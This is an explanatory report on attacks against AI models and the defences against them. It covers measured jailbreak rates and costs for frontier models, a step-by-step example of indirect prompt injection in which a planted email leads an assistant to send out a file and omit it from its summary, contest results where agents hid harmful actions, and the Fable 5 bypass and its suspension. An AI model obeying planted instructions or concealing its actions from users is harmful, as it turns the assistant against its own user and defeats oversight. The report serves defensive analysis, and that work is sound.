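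FAR.AI failed to jailbreak either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 figure mostly reflects how much testing it did. After 1,000 failures in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 attacks of the same kind would work. If the success rate were that high, an attacker would spend roughly $14,200 to find a jailbreak. Had FAR.AI recorded twice as many failures, the figure would have about doubled, even though the models were the same.

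*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that surviving the test is "not a certificate of safety", mainly because the researchers used only fixed attacks. They excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses because these cost much more to run. Yet Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test is therefore good at exposing weak guardrails but much less informative about strong ones.

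The scoring has limits too. When people checked 600 of the responses, they found that the automatic scorer had missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2 per cent of the failures as successes, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. The researchers judged whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Earlier studies had found that jailbreaking makes a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

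### Gray Swan and Cisco

All four models have since had successors. Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security testing and protective software for AI, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. In November 2026, it reported rates of 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 and 3.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

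These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's results to see whether guardrails have improved, because Gray Swan counts individual breaks, while FAR.AI counted attacks that worked on most requests in a field. A model might have many individual breaks without any attack working that broadly. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. The company says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

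Cisco's figures, from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), are much higher. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that protects models from outside. The paper tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with 6,986 longer attacks in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. Single prompts succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and longer attacks between 8 and 88 per cent.

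The 88 per cent success rate may make guardrails look weaker than they are. The prompts covered all kinds of content, including hate speech and profanity, so it isn't a rate for weapons of mass destruction. Cisco also chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and the models ran without the filters that a finished product may have.

In the study, 3 per cent of single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 25 per cent of longer attacks. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rate fell from 34 per cent for single prompts to 8 per cent for longer attacks. A buyer who looked only at the single-prompt results would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.4 as the safer model against longer attacks. The model with the 88 per cent rate, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, dropped to 43 per cent when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. A customer could switch that mode on or leave it off without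 knowing that it affected safety.

Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, to filters and monitoring of the kind it sells. That may well be right, and FAR.AI recommends something similar. But Cisco tested the models without filters, so its results can't show how much filters would help.

Protection also varies within a single model. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says jailbreaking one model took the team about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. This probably partly explains why Cisco's tests, which covered a broad mix of content, produced higher rates than Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests. Even in biology, though, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends, citing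 the Wall Street Journal.

### What happens over many attempts

Gray Swan's headline rates are for one attempt, and an attacker doesn't have to stop at one. If each attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, it has a 98.6 per cent chance of failure. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51, or 51 per cent

The same calculation gives these figures for the other rates.

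| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 independent attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the table's figures can be too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table suggests, while one who keeps rewording the same bad idea will succeed less often, because whatever stopped it the first time will usually stop it again. An average success rate of 1.4 per cent might also mean either that every attack has a small chance of working, or that 14 attacks in 1,000 always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack doesn't help, and an attacker who knows one of the 14 succeeds on the first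 try.

Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 points towards the second case. Its 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and every tester made even 200, more than 99 per cent of testers would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, or 26 per cent, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others no doubt gave up after a few tries, which would also keep the number down, but the figures suggest that a minority found something that worked and used it repeatedly.

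Account monitoring limits how many attempts a person gets. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts are independent, that each has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, and that each failure has a 5 per cent chance of getting the account closed. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or lose the account has only about a 22 per cent chance of success. With three accounts, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. Monitoring is therefore much more effective when banned users can't easily open new accounts, which is one argument for checking customers' identities.

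Getting past the guardrails once may also not be enough. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so they need either a universal jailbreak or many separate successful ones. Finding many separate jailbreaks is slow, and the developer can notice the failed attempts.

### Whether a breakable guardrail is worth having

Some critics go further and conclude from results like these that guardrails are pointless because none is unbreakable. The premise that none is unbreakable is well supported. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a covert test in November 2026 that supports her claim. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that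 the GAO's investigators asked four popular chatbots for help planning attacks. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced a plan that the investigators considered viable. The investigators tested versions available in spring 2026, which predate the models in FAR.AI's comparison, but FAR.AI's results are also consistent with the premise.

A guardrail can be useful without stopping everyone. Safes are judged by a similar standard, as independent testing laboratories rate them by how long they hold out against someone attacking them with tools. The aim is to make an attack hard enough to deter some people and slow enough for someone to notice the rest. Attackers differ in skill, patience and fear of being caught, so a guardrail that an expert can break in a day may still stop most people who would otherwise have tried.

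There is also good evidence that effort improves protection. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* attributes recent improvements to developers' investment in safeguards, not to the models becoming more capable. Biological requests took five hours to jailbreak, against ten minutes for others, which fits this explanation because developers have worked hardest on biology. Timm and colleagues link the two strongest results in their comparison to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The same 500 expert attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks for one model and none for another, which would be hard to explain if guardrails had no effect.

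This reply works only under certain conditions. First, the cost has to be high for the particular attacker. Anyone can afford $58, and a government or a well-funded terrorist group can easily afford even $14,200. Second, the attacker has to pay that cost. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free until the developer repairs the guardrail, so the speed of repair matters as much as the guardrail's original strength. Third, detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Twelve hours of suspicious requests give a developer a fair chance to intervene, but not if staff read the warning the following week.

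In its discussion of the GAO's test, Homeland Security News Wire argues that how much a weak first defence matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which are unfinished. An attacker with a plan still has to obtain materials and carry out the plan, and other people could stop them at either step. Guardrails are therefore a reasonable part of protection against the worst misuse, but relying on them alone would be a poor choice.

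### The weakest model sets the price

An attacker who can choose between models will choose the easiest to misuse. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 are equally useful for some purpose, the cost of misuse is Grok's $58 rather than Claude's $14,200. Strengthening Claude's guardrails further makes no difference to an attacker who knows this. It still protects Anthropic from being the source of the harm, but the public gains little until Grok's guardrails improve.

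The problem is less severe when the model with weaker guardrails is also less capable, because the attacker then has to settle for worse help. It also differs by field. FAR.AI's random search found cheap universal jailbreaks for two of the four models in cyber but for none of them in biology, so trying several models would have helped a hacker more than someone trying to make a pathogen. Attackers also don't always know which model has the weakest guardrails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker either finds a vulnerable model, gives up, or creates enough suspicious activity for security staff to catch them. That activity is much easier to miss when it is spread over several companies that don't share what they see.

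A single product may include models with stronger and weaker guardrails. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, resisted all 20 jailbreak attempts in tests by NBC News. But ChatGPT sometimes switched users who reached their usage limit to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which was jailbroken in 49 per cent of attempts.

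Rankings can change quickly. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) claims that Grok 4.6, released weeks after FAR.AI's comparison, was the best model on a LatchBio test at refusing disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing routine ones. F5, another company that sells security products, places the later Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Neither source repeats FAR.AI's test, and xAI is describing its own product, but together they suggest that the July ranking may no longer be current.

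FAR.AI proposes a common minimum standard, under which developers would resist known attacks using defences that other companies have already described publicly and deployed. It suggests that governments could require this when they buy AI services. Raising the least protected closed models to the level of the best protected would do more to hinder an attacker who can choose among models than improving the best protected further. This change would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

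## Attacks on a running model that harm its user

Guardrails limit what users can get from a model. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, to turn the model against a user who has broken no rule. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Kai Greshake and a team at NVIDIA with the term "indirect prompt injection". NIST also calls the attack "agent hijacking".

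### Why planted instructions work

A language model works on one long sequence of text. Before each step, the runtime assembles that sequence from the company's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, such as an email or a web page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. But the same network processes the whole sequence, and only this training leads the model to treat a passage as information rather than as instructions. Unusual wording can make the training fail.

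Programmers fixed SQL injection, the similar flaw in databases, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equally firm separation, and it is hard to say where to put one, because a useful assistant has to let outside material affect what it does. If an email says that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the assistant should probably change the calendar. But if an email asks for a contract to be sent to a new address, the right response depends on who sent the email and what the user wants, so the assistant can't decide from the words alone. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks will run a tool when the only authorisation for it appears in an untrusted document.

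Suppose that an assistant can read its user's mail, open files and send messages. An attack could go like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
2. One of the emails is from a stranger. It includes a passage meant for the assistant, which tells it to send a certain file to the stranger's address.
3. The runtime fetches the emails and adds them to the text the model is working on, after the user's request.
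4. The model takes the passage for an instruction and asks the runtime to open the file and send it.
5. The runtime checks whether the assistant has permission to open files and send mail. It does, so the file goes out.
6. The model writes the summary and doesn't mention the file.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the following: a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The paper reports on a public contest that Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several developers. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Users could check the log of the agent's actions for signs of an attack, but Dziemian, Lin and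 colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

### Why few people defend it

Prompt injection can't be defended the way jailbreaking usually is, by appeal to the user's freedom to direct a tool they are using and to read what it produces. That defense applies only if the person getting past the restriction is the user and knows what they are doing. In prompt injection, an outsider directs the user's assistant and uses the user's own property against them. The user, whose files are at stake, hasn't agreed to this and usually doesn't know about it.

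Some cases are less clear. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling an employer's screening model to rank them first. This harms the other applicants and the employer, who is the model's user and unknowingly gets corrupted advice, though people who think automated screening is unfair may sympathise. A website owner who openly asks AI agents not to copy articles is not attacking the agent's user, who can see the request and decide what to do about it. Hiding text that makes the agent hand over the user's data is an attack. A company that plants instructions in its own test mailbox is not attacking a user.

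Because prompt injection harms the user, the user has a reason to put up with some inconvenience if a defence against it gets in the way. Users have less reason to tolerate a guardrail's false positives, because guardrails mostly protect third parties.

Users can make themselves safer from prompt injection by switching to a more resistant assistant, even if other companies sell weaker ones. A resistant model does less to prevent harm from jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can move to a model with weaker guardrails.

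### What Gray Swan measured

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers prompt injection as well as guardrails. The prompt injection test hides malicious instructions in content that an agent processes, and the main score is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps the test items private so they don't end up in models' training data.

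The late-2026 figures below come from iAfrica. Anthropic published the July figures, also from a Gray Swan benchmark, when it released Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes them.

| Model | Developer | Attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Late 2026 |
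| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | Late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Late 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | July 2026 |

The table doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's December changelog refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the two sets of results may come from different attacks. OpenAI's figure is also out of date, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

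Such details can't explain a range as wide as 2.3 to 94.3 per cent. If real cases resembled the test, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 users would succeed against about 23 of them if they all used Gemini 4 Argon, and about 943 if they all used Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron is an open-weight model, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

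Real attackers usually have a harder task than participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns.

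Even so, the 464 participants broke all 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which between 0.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) succeeded. These rates understate how often the agents obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about 53 per cent of those also met the conditions for its reply, such as hiding the attack:

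16% × 53% ≈ 8.5%

A user who noticed the other 7.5 per cent would often notice too late, because the agent would already have acted.

More capable models aren't necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between the models' scores on a science exam and their resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the exam, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. The researchers attribute resistance mainly to how each developer trains its models. The models also share weaknesses. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

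Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so in some cases almost every attack seems to fail.

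Buyers should check that a published rate measures the attack they are worried about. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* uses "prompt injection" for Cisco's tests, in which the attacker talked to the model directly, as a jailbreaker does. Those results are weak evidence about whether a stranger's email can hijack an assistant. When VentureBeat compared developers' own reports in mid-2026, Anthropic had published prompt injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none.

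### Making the model resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside material, and can add detectors for such instructions. The results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, had a hijacking rate of 31 per cent before safeguards engaged. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in its own software, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards around the model.

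As with FAR.AI's failed jailbreaks, a score of zero only sets an upper limit on the attacks' true success rate. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that limit is about 2.3 per cent (3 ÷ 129). Attackers also change their methods once they know the defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

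Training a model to resist attacks can make it complete fewer of its users' tasks. *Heads of Security* (2026) measured this effect for two methods of training Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One was an existing method called SecAlign. The other was the paper's own, which adds learned gates to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the rest. The table gives the share of users' tasks that the model completed on three benchmarks.

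| Benchmark | Attack present | No added defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Yes | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDyn | No | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Yes | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| WASP | No | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | Yes | 62.4% | 79.8% | 81.4% |

On AgentDojo, attacks made the undefended model fail about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, so an attack can harm the user even when it steals nothing. Both defences prevented most of that loss, and both also helped when there was no attack. This result alone would suggest that the defences have no drawbacks for the user.

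The results were different on AgentDyn, which uses more open-ended tasks. SecAlign still helped, but the paper's own method cut the completion rate by almost half, from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. One possible reason is that an agent doing open-ended work often has to act on what it finds, and a model trained to distrust outside material may ignore useful instructions along with malicious ones. If so, developers who test a defence only on simple tasks will underestimate how many tasks it causes an agent to fail.

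SecAlign looks like the better choice for usefulness, but it doesn't make a model immune to attack. Participants in Gray Swan's contest also broke a SecAlign model with 70 billion weights, one of the 13 models in the contest.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A company can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and limit the damage. In the mail example, the theft requires the model to read a stranger's text, open a private file and send a message to a new address, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it.

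The simplest limit is to give the assistant fewer permissions. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it, and one that answers colleagues could be allowed to write only to people in the address book. Ordinary code in the runtime enforces these rules, so the stranger can't get around them by persuading the assistant. However, the assistant can't do jobs that need a permission it lacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, cites a system called Progent that controls agents' privileges in this way.

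Experts regard this as important work that is still to be done. Those whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among the field's needs, behind only a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. They wanted permissions that are fine-grained and that an organisation can govern by policy. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, as the paper discloses.)

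Another limit is to require the user's approval before the assistant acts. If an assistant takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes five seconds, approving everything would take more than half an hour, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. If only 20 of those actions send something out or can't be undone, approving just those would take less than two minutes. The runtime should write the approval request and show the actual file and recipient, because a model that has already obeyed the stranger may describe the message as routine.

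The most ambitious defence separates trusted from untrusted data. In one version, a model that sees only the user's request plans the steps, while a second model with no tools reads the emails. The second model's output goes back as plain data, so a stranger's text can fill in the summary but can't add a step to the plan. In another version, the runtime labels everything that comes from an untrusted source and blocks labelled text from determining, for example, where a file goes. Computer scientists call this method information flow control. *SPILLWAY* (2026) cites several attempts to apply it to AI agents, including APPA, a 2026 system meant for real-world use.

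Separation doesn't stop a stranger from corrupting the content of an answer. The model that reads the emails can still produce a false summary, and the user may act on it. Separation also rules out some useful requests. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the email has to determine the plan, and the software must either refuse or trust the manager's account. The losses that *Heads of Security* measured for trained defences therefore don't apply to permission limits or separation, which reduce usefulness by an amount that depends on how many of a user's tasks need the forbidden step.

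### Whether the model still matters

Red Hat uses the fact that an agent is a stack of software to argue that AI security is a software problem more than a model problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model is only one part of that stack.
2. A model's bad decision does damage only if the rest of the stack carries it out.
3. Everything except the model is ordinary software, which engineers already know how to secure.
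4. Security work should therefore cover the whole stack instead of concentrating on the model.

The conclusion is sound, and people with other interests have reached it too. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted material from controlling them. The third premise is somewhat optimistic, because in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a flaw in ordinary software.

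The model's own resistance still matters, because a permission system cannot prevent every harm. It cannot stop a false summary, where the damage is in the answer itself and no tool has to run. It also offers little protection when the harmful action is one the assistant needs for its normal work. An assistant that manages a mailbox must be able to mark messages as read, so a permission system would allow the action used in the contest to hide the deadline. The contest's designers chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, which are the hardest for a permission system to separate from legitimate ones.

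The effects of the two kinds of defence also multiply. Suppose the surrounding software stops 90 per cent of the harmful actions that any fooled model attempts. With Gray Swan's figures, 15 attacks would then do damage in about 0.2 per cent of cases with Gemini 4 Argon and 9.4 per cent with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron with this protection would still be about four times as exposed as Argon without it. For Nemotron to match an unprotected Argon, its surrounding software would have to stop nearly 98 per cent of the harmful actions.

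A model's resistance to malicious instructions matters mainly for actions that the runtime has to allow. If the runtime completely blocks an assistant from sending files, the assistant can't send any, even if it readily follows a stranger's instructions.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, reduces the success rate of attacks to about zero by combining a resistant model with injection detectors and the agent's Auto Mode. This is the developer's own claim. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch, according to iAfrica, that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default, since they have to supply the rest of the protection.

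### Usefulness and exposure

An assistant becomes more useful as it reads more, reaches more of its user's data and acts with less supervision. Each of these also gives an attacker more opportunity to harm the user. If an assistant can only draft email replies, the user has to check and send them. An assistant that answers routine mail overnight saves far more time, but an instruction planted by an attacker can take effect while the user is asleep.

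Developers can adjust trained resistance in the same way. *Heads of Security* trained defences at several settings on another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to measure how security and task completion change together. No setting suits everyone. A person who uses an agent to compare hotel prices loses little if the agent obeys a malicious web page, as long as it can't spend money or read private files. A hospital or a law firm could lose a great deal from one leaked record, so it has good reason to accept more interruptions and fewer automatic actions.

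Permissions can change from task to task. An assistant could have read-only access while it goes through unfamiliar mail and get permission to send when the user asks for a particular message. This keeps most of the convenience for people who give their assistant one job at a time. It helps much less with an assistant that handles a mailbox unattended, because its job is to act on what other people write.

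## How serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating scales

A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure how much harm it could do. Two jailbreaks may both work every time, even if one produces a textbook explanation and the other produces a working attack on software that millions of people use. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most capable public model after a report of one bypass, which Anthropic considered trivial. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was. Within five months, Anthropic and then the Frontier Model Forum published scales for rating jailbreaks.

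### From launch to return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger guardrails and was available to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release, because they are so good at finding software flaws, but was now confident that the new guardrails would stop people from misusing this skill.

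SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. Separately, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers had simply presented a security test as a request to fix code.

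The government learned of Amazon's report. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Such orders normally restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. This one barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls.

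CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

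Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Users had complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

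### How much of this comes from Anthropic

Accounts of the government's reasons, including those from CADE and The Decoder, rely on Anthropic as their source. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had to infer which report lay behind the order.

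Anthropic's description changed between its two posts. On 12 June it said that, in a demonstration, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code for one flaw. The two descriptions are compatible, since the company wrote the first within hours of receiving the letter, but the later one is more serious.

Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the guardrails from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to a government assessment, but it is Anthropic's summary and includes no test results. The figure of over 99 per cent is also Anthropic's own, and it applies to one technique rather than to jailbreaks in general.

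An outside comparison by FAR.AI in July, announced in the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,500 attacks. That supports Anthropic's general claim about its guardrails, but FAR.AI published the results four weeks after the model's return and was not looking for narrow bypasses like Amazon's. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

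### Was the suspension justified?

Anthropic's case against the suspension comes to this:

1. The bypass was narrow. It unlocked one kind of task, not a wide range of them.
2. Other public models could do the same task without any bypass.
3. The bypass therefore gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.
4. No developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass.
5. If one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release a new one.

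The main evidence that the bypass was narrow is Anthropic's statement that no tester found a universal jailbreak before launch. The company says that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the guardrails. Amazon's technique unlocked a single behaviour, finding and fixing flaws in code. However, even a technique that unlocks one behaviour can have many possible targets, because an attacker could ask the model to find flaws in any program whose code they can obtain.

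Anthropic has more direct evidence that other models could do the same. It reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Kimi K2.7 matters most because it is open-weight, so an attacker could run it without an account or any monitoring. Anthropic chose and ran the comparison itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it.

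The bypass may still have helped attackers. Flaws that every model can find are easy ones, so they can't show what the strongest model would have done with hard ones. The important question is whether the same technique could have led Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". It doesn't make clear whether its staff tried the technique on difficult software and failed, or whether Amazon's report contained no difficult examples. Failed attempts would be strong evidence that the bypass was harmless, while a lack of difficult examples would be weak evidence.

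Officials had some reason to worry about a way around Fable 5's guardrails. Techzine repeats a statement that the NSA used Mythos, the same underlying model, to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If that is accurate, any bypass deserved a quick investigation. But Techzine thinks the fears about Mythos are unjustified for now.

Anthropic is right that no company could comply with a rule that required withdrawing any model with a narrow bypass. Its argument is weaker against a short suspension while experts find out how far a bypass reaches. On 12 June the model had been public for three days, and the government may not have had the comparison with other models that Anthropic published later.

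Even so, a less drastic measure was probably available. Fable 5 already had classifiers for cybersecurity requests, so Anthropic could have sent all such requests to a weaker model for a few weeks without affecting other users. A ban by nationality is also poorly matched to the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. And a developer can fix a bypass faster if someone tells it what the bypass is. On the published evidence, the suspension was out of proportion to the bypass, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted.

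Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic's decision to block Amazon's technique is slightly hard to reconcile with its assessment of the technique. If the technique allowed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", blocking it prevented little harm and inconvenienced programmers. Anthropic may have accepted this inconvenience to get the model back, or as a precaution in case the technique turned out to allow more than defensive work.

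### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

For years, software security has had a common measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw out of ten and helps companies decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that security practitioners can best understand a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting such a flaw. The comparison is imperfect, since software flaws are generally easier to find and repair than jailbreaks, as Anthropic notes. Also, a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, whereas the harm from a jailbreak depends partly on what else an attacker could use.

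In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity, and graders use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What graders ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools already do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
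| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

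The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0 ("informational"). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A grader may raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as details of a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable and works on nothing else. Other reasons are that the developer can't repair the weakness soon, or that an attacker could combine it with another weakness.

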